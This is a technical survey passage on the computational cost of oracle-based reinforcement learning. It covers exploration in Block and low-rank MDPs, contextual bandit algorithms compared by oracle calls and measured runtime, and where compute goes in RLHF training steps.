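Supervised learning on pairs of consecutive images is enough to solve the guessing environment. Suppose the agent guesses at random and labels each pair with its guess. The label is the first image's bit if the count of correct guesses went up and the opposite bit otherwise, so the two hidden states determine it. The learner trains a predictor on these pairs, then fixes one second image and varies the first. The predictor outputs either the correct bit for almost every first image or the wrong bit for almost every one. The learner doesn't know which, but it can keep both the policy that guesses the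 predicted bit and the policy that guesses the opposite, and one of them nearly always guesses right.

Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression suffices for exploring any Block MDP in ordinary episodes. For each action, their algorithm collects real consecutive pairs in which the agent took that action, and mixes them with pairs whose second image comes from a different episode. The oracle learns to distinguish the two kinds of pair, which reveals how likely each transition is. Images from the same room get nearly the same predictions, so the algorithm can group them without room labels. It then trains a policy to reach each group and moves on to the next step.

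They also prove the converse, so two-context regression is a minimal oracle for this task. Given a pair of images with label y, the reduction shows the first image to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which guesses a number a. The reduction then shows the second image with probability 1 − (a − y)² and a dead end otherwise. A policy that reaches some room as often as possible must guess the average label for pairs whose second image comes from that room. An algorithm that explores every room therefore returns a good predictor for each room. The reduction then chooses which predictor to use for a new pair by running one-context regression on the predictors' errors.

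The converse relies on the mild assumption that there are two extra states that every decoder in the class recognizes. It applies to a demanding form of exploration, in which the learner must reach every hidden state almost as often as possible. Rohatgi and Foster leave open whether a weaker oracle could be enough to maximize a single reward.

### Returning to an earlier state

If the learner can return to any observation it has already seen and try another action, it can guess both 0 and 1 for the same image in the guessing environment. Exactly one guess raises the count, so labeling the next image with the guess is informative again, and one-context regression is enough.

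Rohatgi and Foster extend this to all Block MDPs. Their algorithm stores a set of images, resets to a random one and takes a random action. It labels the next image by whether it came from a particular stored image and action. The average label depends only on the next image's hidden state, as one-context regression requires. One-context regression doesn't suffice without resets, so resets can save computation.

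The oracle is only nearly minimal, because the converse covers only regression with noise-free labels. The reduction is polynomial but extremely demanding. With ten hidden states, ten steps and an allowed error of 0.1, the algorithm's settings assume a regression error below 10^-48. The result is good evidence about the oracle that exploration needs, but the algorithm isn't practical.

Being able to choose where to restart matters. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that a learner can need exponentially many episodes in H if it can restart only from states drawn at random from a given distribution and must return a policy from a given class. This holds even if the class contains an optimal policy and no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the distribution does. A better oracle wouldn't help, because the learner lacks information.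 The result doesn't contradict the one for Block MDPs, because Li's construction allows so many decoders that log|Φ| is exponential in H.

Under a stronger coverage condition, the exponent falls from H to √H. Li's algorithm for this case calls a policy-optimization oracle only about √H times, or about ten calls for a task with 100 steps. But if that task has two actions and a coverage constant of 8, the algorithm's bound on the number of episodes exceeds 10^24.

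### Where regression fails even with resets

In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving from x to x′ under action a is a sum of d products, each of a feature of (x, a) and a feature of x′. Block MDPs are a special case. Rohatgi and Foster examine a class between the two, in which the way the agent enters a hidden state can affect which observations it is likely to see there. For instance, a robot that enters a room through the north door may see the south wall more often than one that enters through the west door.

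This defeats the reset algorithm, because the probability that an image came from a particular starting point now varies between images of the same room, so no function of the room fits the labels. Rohatgi and Foster prove that the difficulty isn't specific to their algorithm. They take decoders that are linear threshold rules, for which the one-context regression oracle can be implemented in polynomial time even with noisy labels. If a cryptographic problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, exploration with resets still has no polynomial-time algorithm for these decoders, so the oracle isn't enough.

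### What planning costs in regressions

Algorithms for low-rank MDPs therefore tend to assume more than regression on labels. Huang and colleagues compare three of their oracles by the number and accuracy of the supervised-learning calls that the best-known methods need to implement them. Each oracle starts from a model of the environment or a set of possible models:

- **Policy evaluation** predicts the total reward that a fixed policy will earn from each state and action.
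- **Planning** predicts the total reward that the best policy will earn.
- **Constrained planning** predicts the highest reward that any policy could earn under any model that fits the data, which is a form of optimism.

The constant C measures how well the training examples cover the states and actions that can come next. The last column uses A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps, an error of ε = 0.1 and C = 1, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

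| Oracle | Calls | Error allowed per call | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | 1 | ε²/H | 0.001 |
| Planning | H | ε²·(A·C)^(−2H) | 10^-14 |
| Constrained planning | 2^(d²)·H | ε²·(A·C)^(−2H) | 10^-14 |

Evaluating a policy takes little computation because the learner can simulate it in the model, record the total reward and fit that total with a single regression. The standard planning method works backward and, at each step, fits the highest predicted value among the next actions. If the predictions have an average error of e across four actions, all of the error could be in the action with the highest prediction, so the error in the maximum could be 4e. Over ten steps, an error can grow by a factor of about 4^10, or a million, so the squared error must be smaller by a factor of about 10^12. If C were 2 instead of 1, the allowed error would fall from 10^-14 to about 10^-20.

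With ten features, regression error falls roughly like 10/n, where n is the number of simulated transitions, so an error of 10^-14 takes about 10^15 transitions. These require no human labels, but there are too many to simulate. For constrained planning, the method tries every model on a fine grid. With d = 5 features, this takes over 300 million calls according to the table, each as accurate as in ordinary planning.

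These figures are all upper bounds for particular methods. Huang and colleagues say that more efficient reductions may exist and that lower bounds are an open problem, so the hierarchy doesn't prove that planning is harder than evaluation.

The paper's own algorithm gives reason to doubt that planning needs such accuracy. It chooses an action rule for the last step, evaluates the actions at the previous step given that rule, picks the best one, and continues backward. Because the rules for later steps are fixed during each evaluation, the errors add instead of multiplying. In the same example, each regression needs an error of about 4 × 10^-9. This is still strict, but it is 400,000 times looser than 4^(−20)·ε², which is about 10^-14. The algorithm only has to find a good policy from the starting state, whereas the planning oracle must predict optimal values throughout its data distribution.

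Huang and colleagues' algorithm explores low-rank MDPs using only supervised learning, which seems to contradict Rohatgi and Foster's hardness result. But Rohatgi and Foster's oracle predicts labels, while Huang and colleagues' oracle fits a complete model of transition probabilities, from a class that also specifies the features of the next state. The learner must then be able to simulate that model. Both tasks are supervised learning, but modeling the distribution of the next image is much more ambitious than predicting whether a robot will reach its charger.

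### Do these results apply to language models?

None of these theorems is about text, so what follows is inferred from them. When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and choosing a token adds it to the end. Foster and colleagues note that these transitions are deterministic and known in advance, which makes the problem statistically equivalent to choosing a whole response in one step. A developer can also restart generation from any partial response without extra work.

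The separation for ordinary episodes therefore doesn't apply directly. It requires random transitions between hidden states that the learner can't identify, and it requires that the learner can't return to an earlier observation. The low-rank separation allows resets but still requires transitions the learner doesn't know.

The positive results don't carry over easily either. Regression suffices for one-step problems when the learner can try every action, but a language model has far too many possible responses to try them all. Treating each token as an action reduces the number of actions to 50,000, but the algorithms then need partial responses to fall into a small number of hidden states. This is plausible for a reward that only checks whether brackets balance, since only the nesting depth and whether a mistake has already occurred matter. Nobody has shown that anything similar holds for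 helpfulness or for the correctness of a proof.

The satisfiability example shows that prediction can also be insufficient for text. Its one-weight reward is so easy to fit that a program could replace the regression oracle, as in the argument of Golowich and colleagues, and the problem would still be NP-hard at β = 1/n. The example needs no cryptographic assumption. A regression oracle for value networks doesn't avoid the difficulty, because nearly all its labels are zero unless the reference policy has good coverage.

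Of the three oracles, policy evaluation transfers most naturally, since developers already train value networks in much this way. For text, with 50,000 tokens to choose from at each of 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the planning formula allows an absurdly small error of about 10^-942. The formula is only an upper bound for one method, so this result is a reason to avoid that method's worst-case analysis, not evidence that training a language model is impossible.

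The theorems about ordinary episodes are more relevant when a model holds a conversation or uses tools. The next observation then comes from a person or another program, so the model can't predict it with certainty. Restarting may also be impossible, because a developer who returns to an earlier point in a transcript can't make the user forget what came after it.

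## Do counts of oracle calls predict practical cost?

In the previous section's example, planning a ten-step task took only ten regression calls, but each of them needed about 10^15 simulated transitions. If an algorithm makes N calls, its total cost is

cost = c(n₁, ε₁) + c(n₂, ε₂) + … + c(n_N, ε_N) + W.

Here nᵢ is the number of examples in the i-th call, εᵢ is the error that call may make, c is the work done in a single call, and W is all the work outside the oracle. N is the number of terms in the sum, but it doesn't determine how large any of them is.

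The function c also depends on the reward class. For logistic regression, reducing the allowed error from 0.1 to 0.05 adds only a few passes over the data. For the proper method that Goel and colleagues use to fit a single ReLU, the same reduction raises a factor in c from 2^100 to 2^400.

### One problem, several oracles

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a prompt, picks one of K candidate responses and observes a numerical reward for that response only. Several algorithms solve this problem with different oracles, so it is useful for comparing counts of oracle calls with practical cost.

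Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, assume an oracle for cost-sensitive classification over a class F of policies. Over T rounds, the algorithm achieves the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, with about √(KT/log|F|) calls. Its predecessor, Randomized UCB, needed about T^5. (The authors of Randomized UCB nicknamed their own work the "monster paper", which explains the later title.)

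Simchi-Levi and Xu use offline regression instead and assume realizability. Their algorithm needs about log T oracle calls, or log log T if T is known in advance. They compare it with two other regression methods. RegCB, which Foster and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses about T^(3/2) calls to compute confidence intervals. SquareCB, from Foster and Rakhlin's *Beyond UCB*, calls an online oracle in every round.

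For K = 10, T = 10^6 and log|F| = 20, ignoring constants, the counts are:

| Algorithm | Oracle | Calls | Examples read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized UCB | Classification | 10^30 | Up to 10^36 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Classification | 700 | Up to 700 million |
| RegCB | Weighted offline regression | 10^9 | Up to 10^15 |
| SquareCB | Online regression | 1 million | 1 million |
| Simchi-Levi and Xu, T unknown | Offline regression | 20 | 1 million |
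| Simchi-Levi and Xu, T known | Offline regression | 4 | 1.3 million |

SquareCB makes 50,000 times as many oracle calls as the 20-call algorithm but processes about the same number of examples, because each of its online calls processes only one.

Going from 20 calls to four doesn't reduce the number of examples the oracle has to process. The 20-call version refits after rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time on all the data so far, for a total of about T examples. The four-call version, which is given T in advance, refits after roughly 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds. Its calls are larger, and its regret bound is slightly worse.

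Simchi-Levi and Xu describe the step from about √T calls to log T as an exponential improvement, which in this example is a factor of 35. Replacing classification with regression is probably the bigger gain, since finding the best policy is intractable even for some simple classes. That gain affects c and doesn't appear in the count. The two algorithms also have different guarantees, because Agarwal and colleagues don't assume realizability.

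### How often to refit

A learner that refits from scratch on all past data after every round reads about T²/2 examples, or 5 × 10^11 for T = 10^6. Refitting once per doubling epoch reduces that to about a million. Calls fall by a factor of about 50,000 and examples by a factor of about 500,000, so the call count understates the saving.

For a linear class, making fewer oracle calls may not reduce computation. With 1,000 features, adding one example to an existing least-squares fit takes about a million operations, so a million updates take about 10^12. A single batch fit to all the data takes roughly the same number.

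A neural network has no such exact update. A developer can start training from the previous weights, but the computation needed depends on how far the new data move the solution, which is hard to predict.

Epochs also affect when the algorithm makes its oracle calls. Agarwal and colleagues give two schedules with the same bound on total calls. One makes each epoch twice as long as the last, with about 700 calls at the end of a long epoch. The other updates in about 1,000 of the million rounds, with roughly one call each time. The second would work much better for a website that has to respond to every visitor.

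### The work between calls

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm has to construct the data for each call. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies and assigns every candidate response to every past prompt an artificial reward, which is an estimate of the real reward plus a bonus that is larger for responses the mixture rarely chooses. With ten candidates per prompt and a million prompts, it computes 10 million artificial rewards per call, or about 7 billion over 700 calls.

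Simchi-Levi and Xu need much less. In each round, their algorithm predicts the reward f̂(a) of every candidate a and finds the highest prediction, f̂(a*). Every other candidate gets the probability

p(a) = 1/(K + γ·(f̂(a*) − f̂(a))),

and a* gets the rest. With K = 10 and γ = 100, a candidate whose predicted reward is 0.1 below the best has a 5% chance, and one that is 0.5 below has a 1.7% chance. This takes about K operations per round, or 10 million over the whole run.

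Qin and Zhang extend this approach to large sets of responses and still make only about log T regression calls, or log log T if T is known. But in each round, the learner also has to solve a design problem. It chooses the distribution p that minimizes the largest value, over competing distributions λ, of

E_λ[f̂] − E_p[f̂] + V(p, λ)/γ.

The difference between the first two terms is the predicted reward that p gives up relative to λ. V measures how poorly data from p would reveal the reward of λ. It is the largest value, over pairs of reward functions g and g′, of

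(E_λ[g − g′])² / (ε + E_p[(g − g′)²]).

V is large if two reward functions nearly agree on the responses that p usually gives but disagree on those that λ gives. Computing V for even one p and one λ requires searching over pairs of reward functions, which is a non-concave maximization for general classes. The learner would have to solve it inside a min-max problem in every round. In the running example, the learner would make 20 regression calls but solve almost a million of these design problems, and the oracle count includes none of them.

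Qin and Zhang therefore let the learner replace V with an upper bound that is easier to compute. They give three:

- For K separate responses, the bound is the sum of λ(a)/p(a).
- If the reward for each prompt is an increasing function of a weighted sum of known features, the bound is κ²·tr(Σ_p⁻¹Σ_λ). Σ_p and Σ_λ are the average outer products of the features under the two distributions, and κ measures how much the function's slope varies.
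- If the learner competes only with distributions that give no response more than 1/h times its probability under a base distribution μ, the bound is (1/h)·E_μ[λ(a)/p(a)], where λ(a) and p(a) are now densities relative to μ.

Each bound is convex in p and linear in λ, so standard methods can solve the min-max problem efficiently. The exact V is also tractable if the class is small enough to write out as a table of functions and responses.

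The choice of solver still affects the amount of computation. Qin and Zhang's general-purpose method takes about K/ε iterations for K separate responses. Their theorem sets ε = 1/T, which gives 10 million iterations per round and 10^13 over the run, ignoring logarithms. A version with larger steps needs about 140 iterations per round. Both versions use the same number of regression calls as Simchi-Levi and Xu's simple formula.

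The third bound is the most natural for a language model, with π_ref as the base distribution. The learner couldn't sum over every possible response, so it would have to estimate averages by sampling. This would move much of the computation from the regression oracle to the sampling oracle.

### Measured times on bandit problems

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on 781,265 news articles with 47,152 features. The learner guessed whether each article belonged to a certain category and found out only whether it was right. They compared bandit methods with ordinary supervised learning:

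| Method | Error rate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 5.1% | 5.3 |
| Online Cover | 5.3% | 12 |
| Bagging with 16 predictors | 5.9% | 275 |
| Explore first, then stop exploring | 8.1% | 2.6 |
| LinUCB with 1,000 features | 12.8% | 212,000 |
| Random exploration 10% of the time | 14.8% | 17 |

Online Cover is a variant of the algorithm in the theorem. With two possible guesses and log|F| = 20, the theorem's count is about 280 calls, which would take about 25 minutes if each took as long as the supervised run. Online Cover instead makes a small update after every article, and its roughly 780,000 updates took 12 seconds in total.

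LinUCB, an optimistic method for linear rewards, makes no calls to a classification oracle, yet it was by far the slowest method. It spends its time on matrix calculations, and it took 59 hours even after Agarwal and colleagues compressed the features to 1,000. The software may explain part of the gap, since LinUCB was the only method they didn't build on Vowpal Wabbit, a fast learning program. An approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix took about an hour.

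Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, ran a much larger comparison on more than 500 datasets. They considered exact oracle calls impractical because the dataset grows after every round, so they replaced them all with online updates. They ranked the methods by prediction error, not running time.

An approximate version of RegCB did best overall, and a purely greedy method, with no deliberate exploration, came a close second. The earlier table lists a theoretical count of a billion calls for RegCB, but the implementation avoids nearly all of them. To find the highest plausible reward for an action, it adds an invented example, as in the earlier check for disagreement between reward functions. It then uses the current predictor and a binary search to estimate how much weight the example can have, without refitting.

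The bake-off also shows that a "call" isn't a fixed unit of work. In Vowpal Wabbit, one online classification update consists of K regression updates, one for each action, while a method that regresses only on the chosen action needs just one. For the learner that explores at random a fixed fraction of the time, the single-update method was also more accurate than the two classification versions, with at least 133 more statistically significant wins than losses against each.

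Ignoring constants, Li and colleagues' constant-time updates for language-model reward models should in theory be about 56,000 times faster on 6,400 comparisons than refitting after each one. Both methods make the same number of oracle calls if they update after every comparison. On four A800 GPUs, the constant-time updates were only 3.3 times faster, which neither the formula nor the call count would have predicted. The speedup was most likely this small because both methods do a lot of the same work, such as running the language model to compute features.

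The constant-time method also doesn't need to store old comparisons. When it collects comparisons actively, its memory use stays the same as the dataset grows.

### Where the time goes in RLHF

An RLHF training step consists of generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical times for one PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, where the policy generates 128 responses of 512 tokens. *RELACE* (2026) reports averages over the first 200 training iterations of a language agent on long tasks.

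Scoring takes much more time in other setups. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a second language model judges each response against several criteria. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures PRIME, which scores intermediate steps with a learned reward model, and GRPO, which uses no such model.

Times in the table are in seconds. "Scoring" includes any calculation of token probabilities for finished responses, and some totals include other work, such as saving the model.

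| Setup | Generation | Scoring | Update | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 70 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 30–45 | 9–14 | 8–12 | 50–75 |
| *RELACE* | 49 | 11 | 9 | 86 |
| Language-model judge | 40 | 60 | 15 | 115 |
| The same with a cheaper judge | 40 | 18 | 15 | 73 |
| PRIME | 211 | 475 | 382 | 1,068 |
| GRPO | 196 | 0.07 | 76 | 272 |

The rows come from different models and hardware, so the shares are more informative than the seconds. Generation takes about 72% of a GRPO step but only 20% of a PRIME step. The two methods spend similar amounts of time sampling, so their sampler-call counts would probably be similar, even though a PRIME step takes four times as long.

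The two rows with a language-model judge differ only in which model is the judge. Switching to the smaller model cut scoring time by 70% with the same number of calls, but gave slightly worse results on a set of health questions. Scoring one batch while generating the next would reduce the whole step to about 55 seconds, again with the same number of calls.

Language models also read text much faster than they write it. One of the scoring stages in *RELACE* computes the probabilities of tokens that the agent has already produced. The model can process these tokens in parallel, so this stage takes about 14% as long as generation. If a theorem counts reading and writing alike as "calls to the model", a running time estimated from that count could be off by a factor of seven.

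Oracle calls can also contain other oracle calls. Ten rounds of the training loop described at the start required 10 policy optimizations and 20,000 samples. Each policy optimization counts as one call in the theorem. If it takes 200 PPO steps like those in the first row, it keeps 64 GPUs busy for about three to four hours and generates 25,600 responses internally, which is more than the 20,000 samples counted for all ten rounds.

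### What does one sample cost?

The compute for sampling calls is the easiest to estimate, because it is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. But the server time per token depends on how many responses the hardware generates at once. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured 1,453 tokens per second on a generation server working on 24 responses, and 103 on one with a single response left. The last response therefore used about 14 times as much server time per token.

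Hardware often sits mostly idle because response lengths vary so much and the short responses finish early. In a million real conversations, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. When five responses moved from a busy server to an idle one, total throughput rose by 40% with the same number of responses in progress. The backtracking sampler VGB must take its steps one after another, so a developer would need to run many prompts at once to get the lower price.

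A sampling count gives a useful estimate of compute time once the load and response length are known. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 64 GPUs generate 128 responses in 30 to 45 seconds, so each response takes about 15 to 23 GPU-seconds. At that rate, the trillion draws in the SpannerSampling example would take roughly 500,000 to 700,000 GPU-years. A model that used a hundredth of the compute per response would still need thousands of GPU-years, so better hardware alone is unlikely to make those settings practical.

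### When is a count informative?

Counts are most reliable for comparing algorithms that call the same oracle on similar data. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new method, KLQ, with PPO. Both completed almost the same number of training episodes on a summarization dataset in 5 hours 16 minutes. On a dialogue dataset, they took 4 hours 34 minutes and 4 hours 32 minutes. Each update takes nearly the same time in both methods, so if one needed half as many episodes, it would take about half as long.

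Lower bounds on oracle calls are informative even if nobody knows exactly how much computation a call takes. If every algorithm needs at least a million samples, the total computation is at least a million times the minimum needed for one sample. However, a lower bound applies only to algorithms that use the oracle in the way the theorem assumes.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, on some problems, any mixture of policies that explores well enough must contain about √(KT/log|F|) policies. Each oracle call supplies one policy, so their algorithm makes nearly the fewest calls possible for this approach. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm needs only 20 calls because it uses a different oracle and assumes realizability.

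A count of oracle calls can also measure delay. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm needs new feedback only at the end of each epoch, so about log log T batches are enough. Their result is for numerical rewards, but if something similar holds for human comparisons, the four calls in the example would correspond to four rounds of collecting labels. Organizing each round can take days, and that delay could matter more than the computation needed to fit the reward.

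Call counts matter in practice, even though implementations often depart from the algorithms in the theorems. Randomized UCB would need 10^30 calls for a million rounds, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion calls per second, so the count alone rules it out. The effort to reduce that count also led to Online Cover, which took only 12 seconds.

A small count is much weaker evidence, because an algorithm can reduce the number of calls by making each one harder or by moving work outside the oracle. Theorists could fix much of this by reporting the total number of examples read, the accuracy each call needs and the work done between calls. Agarwal and colleagues already report the work between calls, and Huang and colleagues report the accuracy.
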